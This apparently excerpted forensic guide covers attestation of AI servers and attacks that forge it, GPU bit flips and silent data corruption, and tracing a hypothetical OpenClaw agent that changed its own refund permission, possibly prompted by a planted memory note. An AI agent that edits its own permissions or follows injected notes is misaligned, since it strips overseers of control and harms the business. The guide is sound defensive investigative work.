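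For example, if the support agent added a line to its permissions file at 02:20 and the harness reread the file at 02:21, the list would gain an entry with the new digest. Standard entries don't include the time or the program that wrote the file. But if the verifier had collected statements at 02:00 and 03:00, and only the later one covered the new entry, the harness must have reread the file between those times. A harness that reads its permissions only at startup would produce no entry until the next restart, perhaps days later.

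At 2 gigabytes a second, a plausible speed for one processor core, hashing the 16-gigabyte Llama 3 file takes eight seconds. Hashing it every hour would use about 0.2% of the core's time, and every minute about 13%. IMA's list also grows with each software update, and someone has to keep the reference values current, or most failed checks will be false alarms.

To check the weights in GPU memory, an engineer has to copy them out or hash them on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second over the encrypted link, so copying 16 gigabytes would take about a second and a half, and the model's own traffic would have to share the link during that time. The engineer would also need reference digests of the weights as loaded, not of the file. Someone could still change the weights after one check and restore them before the next, and an intruder who controlled the checking program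 could have it hash a clean copy.

Birkholz and colleagues mention a stricter use of repeated checks, in which a protected timer restarts a machine that doesn't receive fresh, satisfactory results. This is meant to stop malicious software from keeping control of the machine, but the restart would also erase any evidence in memory.

### Four cases

The table shows what a verifier would see in four cases, both with launch measurements alone and with run-time measurements of the weights and configuration files added.

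| What happened | Launch measurement only | Weights and configuration measured too |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaced the weights file | Passes | Fails after the next load, and the list names the file |
| The approved harness rewrote its own permissions | Passes | Shows a new digest once a program reopens the file |
| A fault flipped a bit of the weights in memory | Passes | Passes, unless something hashes the memory again |
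| An intruder logged in with a valid password | Passes | Passes, except where the intruder changed a measured file that a program then opened |

If the server loaded the correct weights file on Monday at 18:00 and the wrong one on Tuesday at 04:00, the replacement happened between those times. The retailer's base weights never changed, so it would have to measure its add-on separately. The failed check doesn't show who replaced the file, and a damaged disk block would also cause a mismatch.

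In the case of the rewritten permissions, the passing launch measurement is useful if it covers the harness, because it makes a substituted harness unlikely. The engineer can then concentrate on what caused approved software to rewrite them. If IMA also measures programs, its list may show that a text editor ran for the first time since the restart, but not who used it.

Attestation is almost no help with a memory fault that occurs after loading. If the fault occurs while the startup program is hashing the file, the check fails, but the digest will probably be correct when the engineer hashes the file again. A mismatch that disappears on the second hash suggests either a memory fault or that somebody has since restored the original file.

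Attestation identifies machines and software, not people. If the contractor used valid credentials to log in through the approved login program and ran the approved training script, every program involved would have the right digest. The retailer could have avoided the problem by building the server's image without any remote login or command shell. A matching measurement would then show that the server had started without either.

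Giving each program its own credential can also help. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIRE, which checks a program's user account and the digest of its software image before issuing a short-lived certificate. If the refund service required this certificate, it could distinguish the harness from a script the contractor had started. The certificate still wouldn't show whether the harness was acting on a customer's legitimate request or on a planted instruction.

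### Attested AI in use, and what it costs

According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia's first confidential GPU, the H100, dates from 2023, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting confidential computing for AI by 2024. Meta uses confidential computing for Private Processing in WhatsApp. Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference, according to the grant-evaluation paper.

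Early systems were limited to one GPU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), a paper on how a developer might prove facts about its computing to a regulator without revealing the model, still listed this as the main limitation. Asad and Grunseid have since run protected models on eight GPUs in one server. That would be enough for the retailer, but they didn't test across several servers, and the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs.

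Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, compared the same workloads on the same machine with protection on and off.

| Workload | Slowdown with protection |
|---|---|
| Answering with a 229-billion-weight model, four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Answering on one GPU, with patched and well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Answering on one GPU, with unpatched software in a slow mode | 35–39% |
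| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large differences come from communication, since computation on the GPU runs at almost full speed. Sending one command to a GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test that imitated one step of text generation with about 181 separate commands, protection made the step 2.4 times slower. Bundling the commands into one reduced the slowdown to 4%. In training, the GPUs constantly exchange data over encrypted links, which adds a delay that bundling commands doesn't remove.

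*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports similar slowdowns when models answer, under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. Performance is therefore no longer a strong reason for the retailer to go without a TEE. But Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation takes at startup, and they assumed the hardware was secure.

A few researchers are trying to attest individual answers instead of loaded files. Otsuka and colleagues describe SVIP, a protocol that uses a model's internal signals to show that a specific model produced a specific output. This would partly close the gap between load and use, because the proof would cover the answer given at 15:00.

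### False statements with valid signatures

Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 showed that someone with physical access can produce a valid signature on a false statement. In TEE.fail, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology used a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to recover secret keys, including attestation keys. The device cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a statement about software that the hardware never ran. The researchers also showed that an AI workload could pass Nvidia's GPU attestation while running unprotected.

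Keysight (2025), discussing two earlier attacks of the same kind, notes that a verifier can't tell whether a statement was signed with a compromised key. Each key belongs to one processor, so stealing one doesn't expose the keys of other machines. But a verifier that accepts any genuine processor will accept statements signed with the stolen key until someone discovers the theft and revokes the key.

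In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used about $159 worth of parts to get genuine Intel hardware to sign a false measurement without stealing a key, so that a virtual machine with a backdoor passed as a trusted one. The memory encryption they attacked can't detect whether stored data is out of date. Asad and Grunseid, by contrast, list detection of replayed memory contents among the protections their benchmark relies on. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief access to the machine to insert the device, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

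XCA's attack on AMD's SEV-SNP uses only software, so a malicious hypervisor could forge valid attestation reports without physical access to the server. Clients can also be misdirected when they connect to attested servers. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client checked a genuine server but sent its data to another one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems. An investigator could therefore have a valid attestation report from a different machine than the one that received the data.

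These attacks reduce confidence in a passed check more than in a failed one. An attacker would rarely go to this much trouble to make an unaltered server fail, so a mismatch still usually means that something different loaded or that the reference value is out of date. If the check passes, the approved software probably loaded, but the investigator must also consider who could have reached the hardware or exploited an unpatched flaw.

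### What the chip makers fix

Intel and AMD mostly treat physical attacks as out of scope for these products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change its position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. Intel responded to WireTap, a similar attack on older memory, by saying that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. After Battering RAM, another 2025 attack, Intel pointed customers to another memory-encryption feature on some processors and urged them to physically secure their machines. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the problem, according to SecurityWeek.

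In December 2025, AMD made an exception and released mitigations for a physical attack on its security processor, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as outside the threat model.

The companies do issue fixes for software attacks. AMD released mitigations for a flaw that a malicious hypervisor could exploit (*SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*). Intel (2026) announced firmware updates for TDX in August. After such a fix, Intel adds newly signed components to the set that attestation covers (Intel, *Platform Security Guidance*). If the retailer kept its full attestation evidence, the engineer could look up which firmware version the server was running on Monday night and whether that version had a known flaw.

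An up-to-date version doesn't rule out a physical attack, since DDRop worked on a fully updated Intel system. The retailer's contractor, or an outsider with the contractor's password, could have done everything else remotely, but would have had to enter the server room to forge an attestation with DDRop. The engineer should therefore check the door records too. If the retailer rented the server from a cloud company, only that company would have those records, and its technicians could also have installed the device.

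## How faults in hardware and software look afterwards

An AI system can change without anyone entering the server room or logging in. Memory loses bits, processors miscalculate, disks return damaged blocks, and compilers turn correct programs into wrong ones. Some of these faults leave a log entry with a time and location, while others leave only a wrong number.

### Which faults leave a log entry

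A memory chip holds each bit as a small electric charge, and radiation, wear or a defect can flip it. Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits beside the data so that the hardware can notice. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, worked out how this operates on Nvidia's A6000, a GPU common in workstations and the cloud. One byte of check bits protects 16 bytes of data, and the outcome depends on how many bits in that group flip:

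- If one bit flips, the hardware corrects it and adds one to a counter, but doesn't record where the error was.
- If two bits flip, the hardware detects the error but can't correct it. The driver logs the location to the byte, and the GPU stops every program and needs a reset.
- If three bits flip, the hardware can mistake the pattern for a single flip, "correct" a fourth bit and count a success. The program carries on with wrong data.

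*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of logs from Delta, a computer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. The logs left out single-bit errors but included double-bit errors and the repairs that followed, in which the GPU replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare. An engineer can therefore date a serious memory error quite well if somebody reads the log. During Delta's testing period, one memory error persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it.

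ECC also has to be on for a flipped bit to leave a log entry. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that ECC is off by default on systems with GPUs like the A6000, because it takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%.

Even when ECC is on, it protects only stored data and doesn't check whether the processor multiplied correctly. A defect in the arithmetic circuits can produce a wrong result that looks like any other number, with no error report. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) explains that such defects often show only under certain conditions or after long use.

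Disks keep checksums, so a damaged block usually causes a logged read error, but there are rare exceptions. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2008 study of 1.53 million drives, which found over 400,000 checksum mismatches in 41 months. The disk controllers missed about 30,000 of them, and these were found only when a background job reread the drives.

Wrongly compiled code leaves no entry in the hardware error log either. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. If the translation is wrong, the chip still runs the instructions as given, so it has no hardware error to record.

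| Fault | Entry in the hardware log | Stored weights file |
|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit in memory, ECC on | A counter goes up | Unchanged |
| Two flipped bits in one group, ECC on | Yes, with the location | Unchanged |
| Three flipped bits in one group, ECC on | Possibly a false "correction" | Unchanged |
| Any flipped bit in memory, ECC off | None | Unchanged |
| Processor miscalculates | None | Unchanged, unless a program saves the result |
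| Damaged disk block | Usually | Changed or unreadable |
| Wrongly compiled code | None | Unchanged |

Data corrupted in memory can reach the disk if a program later saves it. The file then has a valid checksum, because the disk computed it from the corrupted data.

### One flipped bit in a weight

Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. An ordinary number in this format has the value

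(−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

Here, s is the sign bit, and E and F are the exponent and fraction bits read as whole numbers. For a weight of 0.5, s is 0, E is 126 and F is 0, so the bits are 0 01111110 0000000. The effect of a flip depends on which of the 16 bits changes.

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
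| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50390625 |

The top exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it raises E from 126 to 254. A model multiplies each weight by a signal and adds up thousands of the products, so a weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸ swamps all the others. Later steps soon exceed the largest number the format can hold, and users notice within one reply because the output turns into nonsense or an error value called NaN ("not a number").

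Flipping the lowest fraction bit of a bfloat16 weight of 0.5 changes one product among thousands by 0.8%. This is the smallest upward step the format allows from 0.5, and rounding a model to bfloat16 already moves its weights by up to half a step. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to detect the flip.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar measured both effects in 2025 by flipping bits in five image classifiers that used a different 16-bit format. The models' accuracy started between 57% and 80%. In the worst of 50 attempts per model, a flip in the top exponent bit cut it to 0.12% or less. Flips in the fraction bits never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

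An engineer who finds one altered weight should compare the bits of the old and new values as well as the numbers. In bfloat16, 0.5 and 0.50390625 differ in one bit. Changing the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would alter three bits, because bfloat16 rounds 0.6 to 0.6015625. A one-bit difference therefore suggests a fault, although anyone who knew this could deliberately choose a one-bit change.

### How often faults happen

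Ma and colleagues recount the most quoted figures, which come from older training runs. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's figure works out to one interruption per roughly 400 GPU-years, or about one every 50 years for a server with eight GPUs.

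This average is a poor starting estimate for any particular server because it includes only the corruption that Meta caught, and because faults cluster in a few bad machines. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* puts the share of affected machines in Meta's fleet at about one in 1,000. A retailer with one of those machines could get wrong results every day.

Silent data corruption still occurs on newer hardware. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists it among the faults Meta's engineers had to resolve when they added AMD's MI350X GPUs to a fleet that had used only Nvidia's. The rate of failed training runs has since fallen to less than half its peak.

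Most logged GPU faults probably stop a job rather than alter a model. Cui and colleagues found that on Delta, GPU memory went over 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware. The least reliable component was a small processor that handles control tasks. Over 99% of its errors left the GPU in an error state and made the user's job fail, which is expensive but easy to spot.

### Training on a faulty machine

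Silent corruption matters most for the retailer's nightly training job, where an early error affects every later step. Ma and colleagues studied this on 15 servers that a cloud company had taken out of service for producing wrong results. They paired each with a healthy server and trained identical models on both. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy servers gave exactly the same results, so any difference on a faulty server came from the fault.

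Error rates varied widely between the servers. In one part of the model's computation, the worst server got 2.9% of the values wrong. Three servers made no errors in that test, although they had failed earlier ones. Errors often came in bursts, and one server trained correctly for 450 steps before its model began to differ.

When the researchers trained new models from scratch, the training loss, the usual measure of progress, looked almost the same on faulty and healthy servers, but the weights diverged steadily. Fine-tuning an existing model on faulty servers mostly gave good results, and the answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have after a different shuffle of the training data. But on one server the loss jumped near the end of the run, and the finished model scored 0% on a set of questions where the healthy one scored 91%.

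This limits what the engineer can conclude from the difference between two copies of the add-on. A pattern typical of training rules out a failing disk as the sole cause, but the training may have run on a faulty processor. If the processor did only mild damage, the add-on would probably fall within the normal variation between reruns.

Other experiments also show that the damage can be hard to recognise. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that silent data corruption can cause NaN values and short jumps in the loss, but can also look like harmless numerical noise. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected faults into two small models and found that the effect depended on where the fault occurred. Errors in the calculations that determine which words the model attends to caused lasting deviations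 in training.

Routine repairs can remove the evidence of a fault. According to *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026), large operators detect a misbehaving server, remove it and return to an earlier saved copy of the model, without finding out which calculation went wrong. That is sensible if the aim is to finish training, but an investigator would want the operator to keep the damaged copy and a record of which server was removed.

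### Bit flips that someone caused on purpose

An attacker can also flip bits in memory that they don't have permission to write to. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows until bits flip. The attacker only needs to run a program on the same GPU as the AI model.

The first such attack on a separate graphics card, *GPUHammer*, ran for 30 hours on each of four sections of an A6000's memory with ECC off. It produced eight bit flips, each a single-bit error in a different row. It failed on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and on a laptop GPU. A year later, *GPUThor* produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four related GPUs with ECC off. With ECC on, it caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent triple-bit error on an A6000. It produced no flips on the high-bandwidth memory or newer GPUs tested.

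Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and examined about 600 million wrong values. Half were zeros and only 1% were NaN or infinity, so a program that screens only for NaN and infinity would miss nearly all of them. Among the remaining bit flips, fewer than 40% involved a single bit, and the low-order bits flipped more often than the exponent bits. The wrong values also tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, such as every 8 or 16 positions, because a GPU handles data in batches. The simulation covered only permanent defects, not stray flips in memory.

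| | Stray flip in memory | Induced flips | Permanent defect in a processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Usually one | One to many thousands | Often many |
| Position | Any bit | Weak cells that the attacker has found | Often at regular intervals |
| Effect | Usually too small to notice | Severe if the attacker hits a high exponent bit | Anything from no visible effect to a ruined model |
| Trace with ECC on | One correction | Many corrections, sometimes uncorrectable errors | Often none |

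A single flipped bit could be either an accident or an attack, and its position does little to show which. An attacker would aim for the top exponent bit, which a random flip in a 16-bit weight hits only one time in 16. But flips in the other bits rarely attract attention, so most flips that people investigate will be in the top exponent bit whatever caused them. Knowing which weight was hit doesn't help much either. In *GPUHammer*, the researchers moved the model's data by a random distance before each attempt, so they didn't choose which weight they hit.

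Many bit flips in a short time are more suspicious, but a failing memory chip can also cause them. The best evidence may be the list of programs that used the GPU at the time. If only the retailer ran programs on it, an attack would require an intruder on the server or an agent that could run its own GPU programs.

### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

Software faults can change a model's answers while leaving the weights and the hardware intact. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic listed on 9 September two bugs that it had fixed. It also denied there that it had ever intentionally reduced quality to cope with demand, another possible explanation for the reports. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which Anthropic published on 17 September, describes three bugs.

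| Fault | Main dates | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
| Wrong settings on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| New code triggered a compiler bug on TPUs | From late August; removed between 4 and 12 September for the first two models | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4 | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared from the choices |

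The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent more requests to the wrong type of server, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed none.

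The compiler bug's history goes back further, to December 2024. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks from the most probable ones. Engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable word, so they added a workaround, and they later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated the probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some steps to a 32-bit format, so two steps could rank different words first.

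On 26 August the engineers deployed a fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding another bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words. For certain combinations of model and workload, that method returned completely wrong results.

Several things slowed the diagnosis. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the reports contradicted each other. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the routine change made that day. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

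The strongest evidence for the compiler bug was a short program that gave the wrong result on TPUs and the right one on ordinary processors, which points to the compiled code rather than the weights. For the other two faults, engineers found the specific error in the routing or settings and corrected it. The evidence for the compiler bug was weaker for some models. Anthropic linked it to Opus 3 because user reports fitted it. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but removed the new code there as a precaution.

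Outsiders must rely on Anthropic for nearly all of this. A customer who had saved Claude's answers since July could have shown that something changed, but not whether the cause was a bug or a deliberate cut in quality. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one commentator was most struck by the apparent lack of automated tests for such faults.

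### The Claude Code problems of 2026

Something similar happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

1. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
2. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from conversations that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. The fix came on 10 April.
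3. On 16 April, it told the model to keep its text short. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

Only the second was an ordinary software fault. The first was a deliberate trade-off that users disliked, and Anthropic had announced it in the product. The third was a deliberate change with a side effect that weeks of testing had missed. From the outside, the three looked like one broad decline.

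Different evidence exposed each cause. User feedback led Anthropic to reverse the first change. The second took over a week to find, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it from the company's own staff. For the third, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. When Fortune (2026) reported criticism of Anthropic's openness, the company replied that it had documented the causes in full.

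### Tests an investigator can run

The engineer should save the memory and the error counters before any restart, because some counters reset to zero when the GPU's driver reloads. The engineer can then check the stored file's digest. If it matches but the loaded weights differ from a clean load, the change happened in memory or during loading. If it doesn't match, the engineer can compare the file with the approved copy.

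Next, the engineer should check the error logs. An uncorrectable memory error at 02:35 on the retailer's server would be strong evidence for a fault if the agent started misbehaving at 02:36. A clean log is much weaker evidence against a fault, because silent data corruption, compiler bugs, and memory errors with ECC off leave no entries. The engineer should therefore list every update to drivers, compilers and settings, then undo the suspicious ones one at a time.

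The most informative test is to repeat the computation on several other machines, using the same weights, settings and input and fixing any random choices.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One machine is wrong and identical machines are right | A hardware fault in that machine |
| All machines with one type of chip are wrong and other types are right | A bug in the compiler or other software for that chip |
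| Every machine gives the same changed answer | Changed weights, settings or shared software |
| Every machine is right | An intermittent fault, or conditions that the test didn't recreate |

Different types of chip never produce exactly the same results, so the engineer needs to know how much they normally differ. Meta trained dozens of models on both AMD and Nvidia GPUs, and the training losses stayed within 0.3% of each other. On identical machines with a fixed order of operations, even a one-bit difference is meaningful.

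During training, operators can run a second copy alongside the first and compare results at each step. Ma and colleagues recommend this because adding checksums to matrix multiplications, which takes less compute, failed to detect corruption reliably. If the two copies disagree, a third shows which one is probably wrong. To save compute while training is still under way, Altenbernd and Wiesner suggest repeating only the latest step when something looks unusual.

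A machine can pass a test and still be faulty, because the test may change the load on its processors. One of Ma and colleagues' faulty servers rarely made errors when they compared results after every part of the model. When they compared less often, which kept the processors busier, the same server made errors at every step. The engineer should rerun the retailer's job at its original size and speed, preferably for a whole night.

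The permissions file needs a simpler check. If it stores permission to issue refunds as a 0 or a 1, those characters differ by one bit in standard text encoding, so a memory error could have changed the 0 to a 1 just before a program saved the file. If the file uses words, changing "draft" to "issue" would take exactly 11 specific bit flips, so a memory error is not a realistic explanation. To check whether a software bug restored an old default, the engineer can look for the same line in earlier versions of the file.

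## Tracing a change made through an AI agent

Suppose the line in the retailer's permissions file changed from "draft" to "issue". A memory fault can't realistically explain that change, and a restored default is unlikely because the engineer finds no earlier version of the file with the new wording. That leaves a program writing the line, triggered by a person, a schedule or the agent's model. The engineer can trace the change back from the file to the process that wrote it, then to the agent's tool call, the model output behind that call, and whatever prompted the output.

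### From the file to the account

Linux records when a file's contents last changed (the modification date), but the file's owner can set this date to any value with one command. It also keeps a change date, which updates whenever the contents, owner or access rights change, and which ordinary commands can't set to a chosen value. If the modification date is Monday 18:00 and the change date is Tuesday 02:20, somebody may have backdated the file, or a program may have unpacked it from a backup, which normally restores the old modification date. Each date records only the latest change, so if the maintenance job saved the file again at 03:00, neither date would show 02:20.

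If the agent runs on OpenClaw, the way the software saves its settings leaves further clues. *Config System*, an outside description of the software, explains that OpenClaw writes new settings to a temporary file, renames that file over the old one and keeps a rotating set of backups. Each save therefore gives the settings file a new creation date, whereas a simple text editor overwrites the existing file and keeps the old date. Gruber and Hilgert found that the backups also record when OpenClaw last changed the settings. An investigator can use the latest backup from before an incident to estimate which settings applied, and compare neighbouring backups to see what changed.

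If the file changed at 02:20 but the time recorded inside it is a week old, the settings code probably didn't write the new line. It could have come from a person with a text editor or from the agent's general file-editing tool. Evidence of failed attempts may also survive, because according to OpenClaw's documentation, the software saves a copy of any settings change it rejects as invalid, with the time in the file name.

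The file's owner is only an account, which several people and programs may use. To identify the process, the engineer needs the operating system's audit records, which exist only if somebody set Linux to watch the file in advance. Each entry names the process that opened the file, the account that process ran under, the process that started it, and the account that originally logged in. The login account doesn't change when a person switches accounts, so if the contractor logged in as "contractor" and then switched to the agent's account, the entry would contain both names. If the harness started automatically with the server, the login field would be empty.

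### From the tool call to the prompt

Suppose the audit entry names the harness. The engineer can then turn to the session transcript, in which OpenClaw gives every entry its own identifier and that of the entry before it:

1. Find the tool call that wrote the file. It contains the tool's name and the exact arguments, and a later entry with the same identifier holds the result. At the retailer, this might be a successful edit of the permissions file at 02:20.
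2. Read the model output that contains the call, with any reasoning that the model returned. Here it might mention a backlog of refunds.
3. Follow the identifiers back to the message that started the run, perhaps a customer's question about a late refund.
4. Check which instruction and memory files the model had in its input. One of them might contain the note "clear refunds without waiting for approval".

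The next step is to trace the note itself. If the agent wrote it, an earlier transcript should contain the call that created it and the conversation that led to that call.

A message labeled "user" in a transcript may not have come from a person. OpenClaw can hand part of a task to a temporary second agent, and that agent's transcript labels the first agent's instructions "user". Scheduled jobs can run in separate sessions, so the engineer also has to check the job definitions and their run history. A missing transcript may still be on the disk, because OpenClaw renames deleted transcripts instead of erasing them. If the runtime log contains a tool call that the transcript lacks, somebody may have edited the transcript.

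### Mapping the traces in OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert located these traces by experiment. They saved an image of a virtual machine's disk as a baseline, then saved another after each action, such as installing OpenClaw, setting it up or talking to the agent. A program listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, contents or timestamps between one image and the next. They filtered out the operating system's background activity, inspected the remaining changes and checked them against what they had done. They also used the source code to help interpret the files.

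They sort the evidence into five groups.

| Group | Examples in OpenClaw | Use in the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning text or summaries, changes of model | Why the model may have proposed the edit |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, backups, personality files | What the agent could do before and after 02:20 |
| Knowledge | Memory notes, user profile, search index | What the agent had stored by then |
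| Communication | Messages, senders, attachments | Who had contacted the agent |
| Actions | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs | Whether the agent made the edit |

Other agents may leave much less evidence. According to Gruber and Hilgert, Walker and colleagues examined Microsoft's AutoGen framework and recovered no reasoning text or structured records of tool calls. Gruber and Hilgert studied only one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, left out main memory and network traffic, and didn't test how long the traces last in normal use.

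Newer versions of OpenClaw keep a separate audit record, but the *config observability* page describes the component that writes it as "best-effort, not a lossless compliance archive". Some ways of sending messages bypass the record altogether, so a missing entry proves little. Existing entries are still useful evidence that something happened.

### Edits that session records miss

When an agent reads or edits a file, the transcript often contains the text it saw or wrote. An investigator can use these passages to rebuild earlier versions of a memory or settings file. But Gruber and Hilgert warn that this method misses every change made outside the agent's tools. If an administrator edited the permissions file in a text editor, OpenClaw's session records would not show it. Gruber and Hilgert did not measure how often this limit matters.

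The transcript can still narrow down when an outside edit happened. Suppose the agent read the permissions file at 01:10, when it contained "draft", and again at 02:40, when it contained "issue". If the agent made no tool calls in between, something other than its tools almost certainly changed the file during those 90 minutes. The engineer would then check the server's login records for that period.

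The agent is harder to rule out if it can run shell commands. The transcript might contain only the command that started a script called "cleanup", and that script may have edited the permissions file. Searching the transcript for the file's name would then find nothing, so the engineer needs the script as it was that night or the operating system's record of what the script did.

### What to secure first

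Under guidelines for ordinary computers, investigators should collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with the processor and memory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this order to AI systems.

| Order | Evidence | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working state in GPU memory | The same or the next request overwrites it |
| 2 | The full input assembled for the model | It usually goes with the request, unless something logs it |
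| 3 | Network and tool traffic in transit | It is gone at once, unless something captures it |
| 4 | The harness's state in main memory | It goes when the program stops |
| 5 | Logs of requests and replies | The operator's settings decide whether they exist and how long they last |
| 6 | Document stores that the agent searches | Documents change or disappear |
| 7 | Records of the agent's actions, and its memory | The agent or the harness updates them |
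| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | They are fairly stable |
| 9 | Training data and its history | They are the most stable |

For a changed permissions file, levels 2 to 7 matter most. The assembled input would show exactly what the model had read, but by Tuesday morning it is gone unless the retailer logged it. The engineer should start with the evidence that an ordinary repair would destroy.

Restarting OpenClaw is risky because at startup it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours. Many Linux systems also empty the temporary folder that holds these logs when the machine reboots. The engineer should therefore pause the agent's process and block its access at the refund service, which prevents further refunds without changing the server's files. The engineer should then copy the main memory, if suitable tools are available, and then the runtime logs. OpenClaw's list of tasks given to temporary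 agents should also be copied early, since by default OpenClaw may delete an entry an hour after the task began.

The engineer should next copy the transcripts, memory files and settings, with all their backups, before correcting the permissions line, because each save through OpenClaw's settings code can delete the oldest backup. The retailer should also quickly ask the card processor and messaging services to keep their records, which they may otherwise delete on a schedule.

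### Where the trail can break

Shared credentials are probably the most common obstacle, and they have little to do with AI. OpenClaw stores the keys for its messaging channels and model providers in files on the server. Anyone who copies the key for the refund service can send requests from another computer, and the service will attribute them to the agent. The two administrators may also share a login, in which case even a perfect audit entry won't show which of them used it. Telegram messages include the sender's name and account number, but a colleague may have sent them from that person's phone.

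Other records can sometimes distinguish between people who share a key. The refund service may have logged the network address behind each request. If it received a refund request at 02:30 and the transcripts contain no matching tool call, someone may have used the key outside the harness. A company that rents its model can also ask the provider for usage and billing records. Staeves and colleagues note that these may be the only evidence when the model itself can't be accessed. If they show no model call around 02:20, the model probably didn't request the edit then, although a script it had written earlier could have made it.

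In a long conversation, the harness eventually replaces older messages with a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. OpenClaw marks where this happens in the transcript. Suppose an administrator told the agent at 22:00 never to change its own permissions, and the summary written at midnight left that out. Someone reading the whole transcript would think the agent had ignored the order, when the order was no longer in the model's input.

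The record of the model's reasoning may also be incomplete. Some providers return only a summary, sometimes with an encrypted version of the reasoning that the investigator can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but even a full record of the reasoning may leave out what influenced the model.

Providers may also update or retire a model without telling customers. The transcript may record the same model name in March and April even though the provider changed the model in between. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a timestamped, verifiable record that links each observed behaviour to the exact model version, settings and documents in use. No standard for such a record exists yet. The retailer avoids part of this problem because it runs its own model and can keep the weights.

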